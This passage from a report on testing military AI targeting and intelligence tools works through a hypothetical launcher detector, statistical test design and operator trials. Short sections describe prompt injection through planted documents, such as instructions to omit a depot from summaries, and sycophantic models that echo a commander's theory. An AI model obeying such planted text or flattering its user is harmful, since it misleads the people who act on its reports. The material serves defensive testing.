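The ministry can use the formula to decide what to ask the vendor to improve. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. To make half the alerts right at the same recall, the vendor would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%, or roughly one empty tile in 1,100. Precision also changes with the enemy's behaviour. If 1,000 launchers deployed during a crisis instead of 100, the same detector would have a precision of about 48%.

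Training on too many images of launchers can add to the false alarms. The Department of Defense mentions "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes in pictures without any because its training set contained too many of them. A detector trained on a set in which half the tiles held launchers may have the same fault.

Vendors often combine precision and recall into one score, most commonly F1, their harmonic mean, which weights them equally. A detector with 90% recall and 45% precision has an F1 of 0.6, and so does one with 45% recall and 90% precision. Given 100 launchers, the first finds 90 and raises 110 false alarms, while the second finds 45 and raises five. A headquarters that sends drones to check detections would want the first. One that drew up target lists would have more use for the second, though neither might be good enough. The Department of Defense notes that decision-makers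 rarely value two models with the same F1 equally. It wants testers to ask the system's users which metric the vendor should have trained for, and considers the wrong metric potentially worse than none.

Averages over several classes of object can hide a failure too. If a test contains 1,000 lorries and 20 launchers, and a model finds 95% of the lorries and half the launchers, its recall is 94% when all the objects are pooled and 72.5% when the two classes are averaged equally. The vendor can quote either figure, so the ministry should ask for the recall on launchers alone.

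### Breaking the results down

The overall figures of 90% and 1% could come from results like these, which are also invented.

| Condition | Launchers found | Recall | Empty tiles marked | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 58 of 60 | 97% | 120 of 59,940 | 0.2% | 33% |
| Farmland | 22 of 25 | 88% | 549 of 24,975 | 2.2% | 4% |
| Snow | 10 of 15 | 67% | 330 of 14,985 | 2.2% | 3% |
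| All | 90 of 100 | 90% | 999 of 99,900 | 1.0% | 8% |

In the desert the tool is useful, since one alert in three is a launcher. In farmland an analyst must open about 26 alerts to find one. The tool also breaks the ministry's fairness limit in farmland, because its false-alarm rate there is more than twice the average. The overall recall of 90% depends on the mix of conditions. In a winter when snow covers most of the region, the tool would find closer to two-thirds of the launchers. Such a drop is plausible, since Maven's reported accuracy also fell by half or more in bad weather.

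Testers should choose the conditions before they see the results. If they sort the same data in 40 ways afterwards, they will find a few conditions in which the detector looks very bad or very good by chance.

### How many launchers are enough

The tool found 10 of the 15 launchers in snow, so the 95% confidence interval for its true recall there runs from about 38% to 88%. If the ministry requires 80% in snow, the test doesn't establish whether the tool meets the requirement. The desert interval, from 58 of 60, is much narrower, at about 88% to 99.6%. Each figure in the table needs an interval beside it, or readers will assume the 67% for snow is as reliable as the 97% for desert.

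For a test in which the detector finds every launcher, there is a simple rule for the size of the sample. If the detector's true success rate were R, the chance of n successes in a row would be R multiplied by itself n times. The testers want that chance to be so small, at most 1 − C for a confidence of C, that a perfect run would be surprising unless the true rate were higher. Solving for n gives

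n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R), rounded up.

The model must detect 59 launchers without a miss to show 95% reliability with 95% confidence, and 299 to show 99% reliability with the same confidence. Testing each of the 72 combinations of terrain, weather, satellite and launcher type for 95% reliability would take 4,248 launcher images.

A zero-failure test protects the buyer but often rejects good products. A detector that really finds 99% of launchers has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 images without a miss. The ministry can allow one miss if it raises the sample to 93, which gives the same assurance and lets the 99% detector pass about 76% of the time. Allowing more misses requires more images but rejects fewer good detectors. Testers must not run the 59-image test, see one miss, and then add images until the result looks acceptable.

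The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but 59 launchers from one satellite pass are not. They share the same sun angle, haze and wet ground, and probably belong to one unit that parks them in similar ways. Because the test includes only one example of the weather, the detector will probably find nearly all the launchers if it works in those conditions, and may miss most of them if it doesn't.

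Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If n images come in groups of m, and results in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the sample is equivalent to about n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) independent images. With a correlation of 0.5, sixty launchers, ten from each of six passes, are equivalent to about 11 independent images. A perfect score on 11 supports a reliability of only about 76%, compared with 95% for 60 independent images. Two launchers from each of 30 passes would be equivalent to 40. Testers therefore learn more from another month of images than from another depot in the same image, and a test report should give the number of passes as well as the number of launchers.

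Testers can't always examine the model directly, because the ministry may buy a finished product with no way to feed images of its choice into the model inside. In these cases, the Department of Defense advises testers to look for typical machine learning failures in the whole system, such as sharp reactions to small changes, and to make heavy use of simulation.

### When the output is a paragraph

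Testers can compare the detector's box and score with a label. The drafting model is harder to test because two very different paragraphs can both be right. The Department of Defense describes the testing of generative AI as still in its infancy and defers most of the subject to later editions.

Karen O'Brien tries to fill part of the gap in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (2025). She was the Army Evaluation Center's chief evaluator for reliability and data science and now works for a defence contractor. The paper covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a fixed library of documents and a language model answers from what the search finds. The launcher tool would work this way if its drafting model could consult earlier reports on the same depots.

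In O'Brien's method, testers list whatever could change the quality of an answer, then vary those factors on purpose. Users differ in experience and make typing errors. Documents may be bad scans, carry their meaning in a table or map, or have been replaced by newer versions. Ten factors with two settings each give 1,024 combinations, and 59 trials for each would mean more than 60,000 scored answers, so O'Brien accepts that testers must choose what to test. For the launcher tool, old documents would be a high priority, because out-of-date records apparently contributed to the Minab strike.

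**Varying answers.** A language model can give different answers to the same question. Buyers often ask for near-identical output every time, but O'Brien regards variation as harmless as long as all the versions are acceptable. Testers can submit the same boxes, scores and dates 20 times and count how many drafts are sound. Different wordings of "two probable launchers" are fine, but one draft in 20 that says "confirmed" is a failure. At that rate, a single run would miss the error 95% of the time, and a headquarters that produces a draft every morning would see it about every three weeks. Twenty runs of one question still test the model on only that question, just as one satellite pass covers only one morning.

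**Invented facts.** Testers can ask about something that no document in the library mentions, such as the name of the depot's commander. The model should answer that the documents don't contain it. O'Brien recommends keeping a list of topics that are certain to be absent, so that any specific answer must be an invention. Testers also need a matching set of questions that the library does answer, since a model that never gave a specific answer would never invent anything. The two results trade off much as recall and false alarms do. A model that answers 70% of the answerable questions and invents answers to 3% of the others is better for intelligence reports than one with 95% and 30%, though many users would prefer the second.

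**Agreement with the user.** Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A model may therefore accept whatever the user has just asserted, which researchers call sycophancy. This is dangerous in intelligence work, where the user may be a commander who already has a theory. O'Brien suggests asking questions where agreeing with the user would be wrong, and the examples in this table adapt them to the launcher tool.

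| Type of question | Example | What a sound answer does |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer is "no" | Whether a launcher is at the northern depot, when none is | Denies it plainly |
| The question contains a mistake | Why all three launchers left, when there were two | Corrects the number first |
| The question contains an exception | Which depots had activity, other than the northern one | Leaves out the northern depot |
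| The documents have no answer | Which unit owns the launchers | Admits that the documents don't show it |

Another test, which O'Brien takes from Laban and colleagues (2023), is to reply "Are you sure?" to a correct answer and see whether the model abandons it. The ministry could also run each question twice on the same evidence, saying once that the commander believes the launchers have gone and once that the commander believes they are still there. If the model's conclusion changes to match, it is repeating the commander's opinion.

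Public benchmarks, the ready-made question sets developers use to compare their models, are less useful here. Their questions may have leaked into the training data, and O'Brien notes that results on reasoning benchmarks often fail to predict performance on real tasks. Testers who write questions from their own documents avoid the leak and get questions that resemble the real work.

Someone then has to grade the answers. Using a second language model is cheap and common, and can work where exactly one answer is right, such as the date of an image. For summaries and judgements, O'Brien prefers a jury of subject experts with a written scoring method, and suggests as a template a BBC study of how AI assistants represented its news. The grading model's errors distort the score. If 80% of drafts are sound, and the grader passes 95% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones, the measured pass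 rate will be 84%. Testers can correct for this if experts also grade a sample to estimate the grader's two pass rates, since (0.84 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40) recovers the true 80%. But the correction depends on the accuracy of those two rates, which may differ between easy and hard drafts. For a few hundred intelligence summaries, it seems simpler to pay analysts to grade them.

The jury should include people who know how their organisation uses "possible" and "probable", and its members should score separately before they confer. Testers should also start a new session for each question, because a previous exchange left in the model's working text may change its answer, and then the trials aren't independent.

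O'Brien's paper is a survey with practical suggestions. It reports no trial and does not show that a system that passes these tests will do well at a headquarters. The tests are better at identifying bad drafting models than at confirming that a model is good.

### Tests against an adversary

The tests described so far use ordinary images and documents, but an enemy that knows the headquarters uses the tool will try to feed it misleading ones.

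**Decoys and camouflage.** The testers need images of dummy launchers and of real ones under nets or among similar vehicles, and should report the results on both separately from the main results. If the region had 50 decoys and the detector marked 80% of them, analysts would get 40 extra false alerts, more convincing than most of the others. A tool that can't tell a good decoy from a launcher may still be usable, since experienced analysts can't always do so either. But the concept of employment should then require a second kind of evidence, such as radar or heat, before anyone acts. The ministry's own deception specialists should supply the test images, and the ministry should guard the results, because an enemy could use them to learn which decoys and camouflage work.

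Automated tools can search for failures by starting with an image that the detector handles correctly and altering it in small, realistic steps, such as a longer shadow or thinner cloud, using each result to choose the next change. The Department of Defense calls this search-based adversarial testing. It prefers this method to a fixed test plan for finding the worst case, because a fixed plan relies on the assumption that the model performs about as well between two tested conditions as it does at them. The tools need a simulation already approved as realistic. Mathematical proof (formal methods) can sometimes establish a limit on how wrong a model can be.

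A search of this kind is useful because it produces a list of conditions in which the tool fails, each with a judgement of how easily an enemy could create it. It doesn't give a failure rate, so finding 12 ways to hide a launcher doesn't mean that the tool fails 12% of the time, or that no other ways exist. The vendor can retrain the tool for the bad cases, but this usually lowers average performance, and the ministry should decide how large a drop to accept.

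**Planted documents.** An enemy can publish false articles or let the headquarters obtain a false document, hoping that the drafting model will repeat it. The text might also contain instructions to the model, such as to leave a certain depot out of every summary, which security engineers call prompt injection. O'Brien recommends adding obsolete, mistaken, contradictory and deliberately poisoned documents to the test library. Working on a separate copy, the testers can count how many drafts repeat a planted claim, how many cite the planted source so that an analyst could catch it, and how many obey planted instructions. No draft should obey them, although even after 59 attempts without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 5%.

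**Poisoned training data.** An ordinary trial will rarely expose data poisoning. The Department of Defense wants the data itself examined, with plots and statistics that reveal odd clusters, duplicates and outliers. It acknowledged in 2025 that no official guidance explained how to meet its rules for approving data sets. For the launcher tool, testers could compare the detector's recall on vehicles and nets that appear only in the broker's images with its recall on everything else. A large gap would justify relabelling those images, whether the cause is sabotage or carelessness.

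**Red-team exercises.** People who play the enemy can combine these methods in ways that no checklist covers. They might place decoys where a planted news story has just reported launchers, so that the detector and the drafting model seem to confirm each other. Their report should record how long they worked and what access they had, because finding no serious failure is a weak result after two days without access to the model but a fairly strong one after three months with full access. They should also be free to attack again after the vendor makes repairs.

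### Accreditation by the geospatial agency

Few headquarters could run all of this for every tool, so there is a case for one competent body doing part of it for everyone. In September 2024, NGA began such a scheme, called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. It covers both conventional computer vision and generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*. Whitworth hoped the Pentagon and the other intelligence agencies would follow its example.

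NGA (2024) announced that accreditation "evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". For the launcher detector, reviewers might ask where the images came from, who labelled them, and whether the vendor kept training and test images apart, which are the questions a border headquarters is least able to answer for itself.

Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, reported the first results. NGA had written criteria for a standard model card and accredited two models, one used by its own Maven programme and one developed by another intelligence organisation. Whitworth promised a swift, repeatable process, unlike "an onerous authority-to-operate", the formal security approval required to run software on a government network. The speech didn't include either model's accuracy or the number of candidates that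 had failed. The only improvement quantified for Maven's models was an 80% cut in the time they take to process data.

In spring 2026 the agency widened the scheme by inviting companies to submit computer vision models for a 90-day review. Brett Markham, the deputy director, said NGA has neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models itself. Companies with accredited models could have an advantage when bidding for contracts, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reported that the review campaign was due to run through 21 July, but NGA doesn't appear to have published which models passed.

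The agency says accreditation leaves it to others to measure how a detector performs on a particular border, test how analysts use it and decide whether a unit may rely on it. These limits are at odds with the commercial advantage of accreditation, because a company will naturally show the same certificate to every customer. The Department of Defense requires models and their data to be accredited "for a specific intended use". A buyer should therefore check which use the certificate covers before considering the name on it.

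Independence is also a concern. NGA runs Maven's imagery work, and one of its first two accreditations went to a model that Maven uses. The pilot also came under the agency's chief AI officer, whose duties included recommending new AI projects, according to NGA. These ties don't prove that the reviews were lenient, and NGA's knowledge of imagery would be hard to replace. But outsiders can't judge how rigorous the reviews are, because NGA publishes neither scores nor rejections. Publishing even the number of rejections would help.

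The focus on procedures does have one advantage over testing each finished model. Whitworth described a field kit called GAMBLER that lets troops train a detector for a new object in hours or days instead of months. A 90-day review of each detector would be pointless because the unit would have moved on, but reviewers could accredit the kit and its built-in checks once. The unit would still need to keep some of its own images, taken on more than one day, out of training to test whether the new detector works.

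## Testing by operators in realistic conditions

Laboratory tests measure how the launcher tool handles images that testers picked. In use, an analyst will look at the tool's output, perhaps at four in the morning with other work waiting, and headquarters will act on what the analyst sends. The ministry therefore also needs an operational test in which serving analysts use the tool for its intended job.

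### What analysts notice

A small mismatch between a tool and its users' procedures can lead to errors even when the tool's output is correct. Suppose the tool gives positions in latitude and longitude, while the drone unit works in military grid references. Analysts will convert the positions by hand, someone will eventually swap two digits, and a drone will fly to the wrong valley. A laboratory test of detection accuracy would not expose this problem, but an analyst using the tool would notice the extra step on the first night.

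Analysts also have information that the software lacks. The tool might write "Two probable launchers at the northern depot, not present yesterday." An analyst who opened yesterday's image would remember that cloud covered the depot, so the launchers may already have been there. The draft presents missing data as an enemy movement, but a tester who checked the sentence against the boxes from both days would pass it.

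Some faults appear only when people are short of time. For example, if a report form holds only 200 characters, a hurried analyst may paste in the tool's paragraph and delete the last sentence, which contains the caveats. In a relaxed demonstration, the same analyst would rewrite the paragraph to fit.

Operators also use tools for tasks that nobody specified. Once analysts have the launcher detector, a commander will ask whether the launchers have left. The vendor built the detector to find launchers, and an empty screen is weak evidence that one has gone, especially in snow, where the detector missed a third of them in laboratory tests. Analysts may rely on the screen anyway. Testers can discover such uses by letting staff officers ask their usual questions instead of giving them a script.

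Some harms are visible only to someone who knows the mission and the place. A tester would count a false mark beside a well as one more false alarm, but an analyst who has watched the region for years may know that villagers gather there on market days and that a low-flying drone would cause panic. Testers can also plant an improper request, such as a staff officer asking the analyst to follow one farmer's tanker for a week, to see whether the tool makes this easy and whether the analyst refuses.

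### Challenges in the Pentagon's 2024 manual

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* sets out how American forces must run operational tests of AI. The department's independent test office approved the manual in December 2024, and the department has since cut back that office.

An AI model's behaviour is partly random and depends on its surroundings in ways that are hard to predict. Training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models, and compressing one to fit a headquarters' smaller computers may change how it behaves. The department therefore wants the model tested inside the complete system, on the equipment that units will use. Where a system contains several models, testers must consider each one and their combined results. For the launcher tool, this means following a detection through to the report.

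Testers also need data that the developer has never seen, including faulty inputs and conditions unlike those in the training set, and they have to decide when they have tested enough. The department suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match real operations. Some conditions are too rare or dangerous to stage, so testers have to use simulation as well as live trials. The model may also retrain during the test, so testers need to record when it does to know which version produced each result.

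The users are harder to assess. Testers must find out whether people can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. A reliable tool may not behave unexpectedly during a week's trial, so testers may have to trigger such behaviour deliberately.

The department also requires operational tests to consider its five ethical principles, and refers testers to its voluntary toolkit for details. Each test team decides how many analysts and cases to use. The manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so the manual would cover the launcher tool's detector but not the model that writes the report.

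### A trial of the launcher tool

The trial has to test the ministry's claim that analysts using the tool report at least 14 of every 20 launchers and send no more than five false reports per 10,000 tiles. The tool and the details below are invented.

The ministry draws 24 analysts at random from the rosters of the border headquarters and similar units. Eight have less than a year's experience, eight have one to four years, and eight have more. The draw is random because volunteers tend to like new software, and it includes beginners because experts may catch errors that a first-year analyst would pass on. If the rules on research let people decline, the testers record how many did. The ministry's own instructors give the analysts the same training that every headquarters would get, and the analysts practise with the tool for two weeks before any result counts.

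Each case contains one morning's images of one sector, cut into 500 tiles, with the previous day's report and the other files a headquarters would have. The analyst has 30 minutes to send a report, enough time to look at about half the tiles without the tool. Eight of the 20 cases contain a launcher that an exercise team has parked under a net, among lorries or in snow. The other 12 contain decoys, water tankers or nothing of interest. Launchers are much rarer on the real border, and people who expect to find something may look harder, so the testers don't reveal how many cases contain one.

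The analysts work four night shifts with five cases in each. Cases arrive at irregular times, and the analysts also have to answer calls and keep the usual log. The pace of the trial should match the pace the headquarters plans for. Army leaders hope that Maven will let a unit make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, according to Probasco. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. A trial that allowed 30 minutes per case would show little about how they would cope at that pace.

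In four of the 20 cases, the testers degrade the network so that images arrive late or at low resolution, or the feed stops halfway. The National Academies note that many commercial AI tools assume a constant fast connection, which units near the front often lack. Testers should check whether the screen shows outdated boxes as if they were current. They should also apply the same fault to the same case whether or not the analyst has the tool, so that network trouble doesn't distort the comparison.

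For the baseline, analysts work with the images, time limit and software they have now. Taking away their usual maps would make the new tool look better than it is. Testers can measure the tool alone, without using analysts' time, by running it on the same cases and counting every box it draws as a report.

Each analyst works on some cases with the tool and on others without it, which statisticians call a crossover design. The testers divide the cases into two sets of ten, A and B, with similar terrain, weather and numbers of launchers.

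| Analysts | First two shifts | Last two shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Six | Set A with the tool | Set B without it |
| Six | Set B with the tool | Set A without it |
| Six | Set A without the tool | Set B with it |
| Six | Set B without the tool | Set A with it |

Each row has two analysts from each level of experience, and nobody sees a case twice. If set A is easier, or analysts tire in the last shifts, this affects as many analysts with the tool as without it. Two nights with the tool may still make analysts search less carefully without it. Testers can check for this by comparing the unaided results of analysts who started with the tool with those of analysts who finished with it.

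Another design shows analysts the tool's answer only after they have given their own. *What is Human in Judgment?*, an April 2026 experiment comparing the US Military Academy with the general public, has participants identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from their wings and tails. They practise on five aircraft with immediate feedback, then classify ten more. After each of those ten answers, they see a recommendation that supposedly comes from an AI system or a human analyst. Evaluators can then see which answers the advice changed. But this design also forces people to take a careful first look, which a tired analyst with a tool might skip, so it suits a separate session better than the main trial.

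The testers record six outcomes for each case.

| Outcome | How the testers measure it |
|---|---|
| Correct findings | Launchers in the report that the exercise team really placed there |
| Misses | Launchers not in the report, divided into those the tool never boxed and those the analyst rejected |
| False reports | Reported launchers that were something else, per 10,000 tiles |
| Time | Minutes from the arrival of the images to a report that the supervisor accepts |
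| Provenance errors | Statements that cite the wrong image, date or score, or no source |
| Workload | A questionnaire after each shift, such as NASA's Task Load Index, and the delay in answering routine calls |

Testers separate the launchers that the detector never boxed from those that it boxed but analysts rejected, because the fixes differ. The vendor can work on the first group, while the second may call for better training or a clearer screen. The measured task time has to include corrections, because a draft that takes two minutes to write and twenty to repair may save no time. Analysts also make provenance errors without the software, so testers count them both with and without it.

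Before the trial, the testers record that they will use correct findings and false reports to decide whether the tool meets the claim, because one of the many other comparisons may favour the tool by chance. They also add a few cases with errors planted in the tool's output. They score these separately to test the claim about human review and to measure over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool.

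### How many analysts are enough

If each case counts as one right or wrong answer, 24 analysts judging 20 cases each produce 480 judgements. These aren't independent, because whether an analyst knows what a netted launcher looks like is likely to affect many of their answers. The correction for images from the same satellite pass applies here too. It divides the number of judgements by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is now the number of cases per analyst and r is the correlation between one analyst's answers. If r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 480 judgements are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is then about 9 percentage points, compared with 4 if all 480 were independent.

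| Analysts | Cases each | Judgements | Design effect | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 480 | 4.8 | 100 |
| 24 | 100 | 2,400 | 20.8 | 115 |
| 48 | 10 | 480 | 2.8 | 171 |
| 48 | 20 | 960 | 4.8 | 200 |

Giving the same 24 analysts five times as many cases adds almost no evidence. Because answers from the same analyst have a correlation of 0.2, the group's answers can never be equivalent to more than 24 ÷ 0.2 = 120 independent ones, however many cases they judge. Recruiting 24 more analysts doubles the evidence.

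This calculation applies when different people work with and without the tool. If 12 analysts had the tool and 12 didn't, each group's answers would carry about as much information as 50 independent answers, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 18 points. A tool that raised accuracy by 15 points could easily appear to make no difference.

A crossover, in which each analyst works both with and without the tool, recovers most of the precision lost by grouping judgements by analyst. The testers subtract each analyst's score without the tool from their score with it, which cancels out differences in general skill. If the tool helps everyone equally, the same 480 judgements give a margin of error of about 7 points. Some analysts will probably use it better than others, though. If their gains vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin grows to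 about 11, and only adding analysts will reduce it much.

If all 24 analysts look at the same 20 cases, the trial shows little about how they would do in other weather or at other depots. The exercise team could instead stage 60 cases, divided into three pairs of sets, and give each pair to eight analysts, two from each row of the crossover. Each analyst would still look at 20 cases, but the exercise team would have to stage three times as many.

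### An experiment with intelligence analysts

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to test a training course instead of a tool. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, 32 US intelligence analysts judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. Each analyst judged about 40 images, attended a 30-minute class and then judged about 40 others. Some analysts saw set A before the class and set B after it, and the rest saw the sets in the reverse order. The researchers collected 2,544 judgements but calculated their margins of error by analyst, which allows for the correlation between one person's answers.

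The paper reports that the class raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4), and that most of the gain came from real photographs. Its results support a smaller gain, from an average of 70% to between 75% and 76%. The analysts who started with set A scored 72% before the class and 73% after it, while those who started with set B went from 68% to about 78%.

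The 9 points are the difference between the two groups' gains, which depends on the images. One group moved from set A to set B and the other from B to A, so the comparison shows that set A was easier. Averaging the groups gives a gain of about 8 points on AI-generated images and only 3 on real ones, the reverse of the published pattern. The class still seems to have worked, since a separate analysis by Kamali and colleagues, which does average the two orders, found that analysts became clearly better at telling the two kinds of image apart (p = 0.003).

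Everyone attended the class halfway through, so the gain may include some benefit from practice. The launcher trial also varies whether people work with or without the tool first, which is possible because testers can take away a tool but not what people learned in a class.

The experiment also had practical problems that a ministry should expect. Technical trouble on a secure server cut the planned 50 images per session to 40. Five test images had also appeared in the class, so the researchers repeated the analysis without them and reached the same conclusion. Comments explaining an answer were optional, and analysts left 250 before the class but only 115 after it. Testers who need reasons should probably require a short one for each case. The analysts had unlimited time and no mission, so the results don't show how they would perform on a night shift.

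### Soldier trials and exercises

Armies often start collecting user feedback long before a formal test. The US Army's TITAN, a mobile ground station, uses AI to turn sensor data into target recommendations for long-range weapons. Soldiers tried early versions at events called Soldier Touch Points, and the Army then judged competing prototypes at a final demonstration, according to the Army's *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype*. In 2024 it awarded Palantir $178.4 million for ten prototypes. When TITAN moved into production, the Army credited four years of soldier feedback, DefenseScoop reports.

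Such trials are a cheap way to find awkward screens and wrong formats while the vendor can still change them. They are less useful for a final verdict, because soldiers who have spent four years shaping a product are used to quirks that will be unfamiliar to a unit that receives it later.

Large exercises add realistic tasks and equipment. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports that more than a dozen contractors showed products at African Lion 2026, an exercise in Morocco, and got feedback directly from soldiers. An American officer said that a decision which "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier took three minutes with a Palantir platform. This compares one timed decision with a recollection, and it does not show whether the decision was right.

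The 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon series, in which soldiers helped to develop Maven, began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters. It now takes place three times a year, according to the Department of War. Probasco counts these exercises as operational tests. They show whether the tool works alongside everything else a unit is doing. In one exercise, an artillery brigade practised loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft and unloading it while receiving targeting data through Maven.

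The tasks change from one exercise to the next, however. Biesecker reports for Defense Daily in *Scarlet Dragon 26.3* that the September 2026 event concentrated on sensors that detect drones. If a detector did better in September than in the spring, nobody could tell whether the software had improved or the task had become easier. One remedy would be to repeat a fixed set of cases at every event, with analysts who hadn't seen them before. Probasco quotes an Army observer who praised the frequent events because units could work on small problems "with less stress". Those conditions make it easier to fix problems, but the tools still need to be tested under high stress.

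Staff can also value a tool for reasons unrelated to accuracy. After the exercise in the week of 30 March 2026, a corps officer told Breaking Defense (2026) that such tools could free staff from "grinding on an Excel sheet" and let them think. Saved clerical time is a benefit, and the launcher trial would record it under time and workload.

### Air Force comparisons of people and software

In the US Air Force's DASH experiments, software and people work on the same kinds of problem, though in battle planning rather than intelligence analysis. The Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the second round, two vendors' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than a commander could read.

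In one case, the Air Force calculated that a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Trials are useful for finding such faults, but the higher figure remains a forecast until someone repeats the test with the change. The results were also less clear-cut than the press release suggested. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the enthusiastic release with a conference speaker's more measured account a few days later.

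In the third round, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of these were viable. The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. At least one algorithm also made fewer errors than the people, Breaking Defense (2026) reports.

The 97% figure is the best system's score, while the 48% figure is typical human performance. Picking the best system after seeing the results usually overstates how well it will do next time. The figures also compare software with people, so they don't show how good a plan a person would choose with the software's help. To measure that, the Air Force would need a third group of officers who pick from the software's plans under the same time limit, and judges who don't know where each plan came from.

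### Formal tests and the 2026 request

The armed services' operational test agencies are responsible for formal operational tests. The Department of Defense has a trusted agent help them choose the test data and keep the data from the developer. Traditionally, a system had to pass developmental testing first and went back to its developers if it failed. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that this sequence wasn't designed for AI, which needs continual retraining, and that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. One speaker told them, "We are not classically trained to do this." Some major Air Force programmes received Maven outside the usual purchasing process, after they were already in service.

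In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave companies 13 days to propose a shared "evaluation harness", software that can put any vendor's system through the same tests and score it. The programme, MYSTIC DEPOT, also seeks benchmarks for government work. The harness must run on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026).

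Under the request, the harness should let experts assess workload, usability and performance for people alone, AI alone and the two together, according to *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026). It should also simulate stress, failing networks and enemy attacks, which are much the same conditions as in the launcher trial. It should give no vendor's design a systematic advantage. A common harness would let a ministry compare two vendors on the same cases.

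The agencies want to assess new models continuously as companies release them. Software can do that for the AI alone, but each comparison that includes people needs analysts who haven't seen the cases. The launcher trial takes about 240 hours of analysts' time for one version of one tool, and repeating it every month would take staff away from the work the tool is supposed to help with. A sensible compromise would be to run the automated tests on every version and repeat the trial with analysts when those results, the interface or the task change substantially.

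### Limits that better design can reduce

Analysts can like a tool that makes them worse at their job. If the launcher tool hid every doubtful box, analysts would have a shorter queue and a less cluttered screen, but they would miss more launchers. Testers can avoid mistaking satisfaction for performance by scoring analysts' reports against what the exercise team placed and recording satisfaction separately. Satisfaction still matters because analysts may abandon an accurate tool they dislike.

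A new product can also perform better in a trial than in regular use, because people may try harder during the trial. Two weeks of practice beforehand and a comparison of early and late shifts both help. But testers can't tell from four nights whether analysts will still open every image after six months.

Rank and deadlines discourage people from reporting problems. A sergeant may hesitate to criticise software that the commanding general has praised, and a tester may soften a finding if the unit deploys next week. Analysts can submit comments under code numbers to testers outside their chain of command, and the ministry can promise to keep individual scores out of personnel files. Testers can set the pass marks and the reporting date in advance. Even with these measures, a senior official can field the tool before the report arrives.

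Testers often lack ground truth. They have it in an exercise, but the exercise team may not hide its launchers as an enemy would. On the real border, a drone may later confirm or refute a report, but nobody checks the places where analysts reported nothing, so the number of missed launchers stays unknown. The ministry can estimate it by sending drones to randomly chosen places without a report, though it would need many flights because launchers are rare. If a report assesses what the enemy intends, the truth may not emerge for years, and testers can judge only whether the sources support the reasoning.

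### Limits that remain

Operator trials are usually too small to reveal rare failures. The launcher trial produces 240 reports with the tool. If one report in 1,000 contained a dangerous fabrication, the chance of seeing one in the trial would be about 21%. Planted errors show whether analysts would catch such a failure but not how often it occurs. To measure its frequency, testers need thousands of automated runs in the laboratory, and they will find only the kinds of failure they thought to look for.

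Analysts also can't see inside the model. They may notice that the tool ignores vehicles under one pattern of camouflage net, but they can't tell whether the cause is sabotage, careless labelling or too few training examples. More analysts or longer shifts won't reveal the cause, so the ministry still needs the vendor's records.

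## Measuring whether analysts trust the tool as much as it deserves

The launcher trial shows whether analysts report more launchers with the tool than without it. To find out whether they followed the tool when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong, testers also have to compare the tool's advice, the analyst's decision and the ground truth in each case.

### Trust as a feeling, reliance as behaviour

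Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether an analyst accepts, checks or ignores an output. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used a survey experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to study what shapes officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. Such work can help a department predict whether officers will welcome a tool, but not what they will do when it gives them a wrong answer.

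One trust score can also mix several opinions. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on research by the psychologists Malle and Ullman, who found that people use the word "trust" for four different qualities: being reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. An analyst might think the launcher detector is capable but doubt that the vendor is being honest about it.

Analysts' trust in a tool can also change while their accuracy stays the same. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, studied 36 active-duty service members trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. The service members stayed awake for more than 24 hours and did four simulated searches, one unaided while they were fresh and three with software that highlighted possible targets. The software behaved the same way throughout. Their trust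 in it fell as they tired, but their accuracy held steady, so anyone relying on a questionnaire at the end of the night would have wrongly concluded that the software was getting worse. The experiment doesn't show that the highlighting kept accuracy up, because nobody searched tired and unaided.

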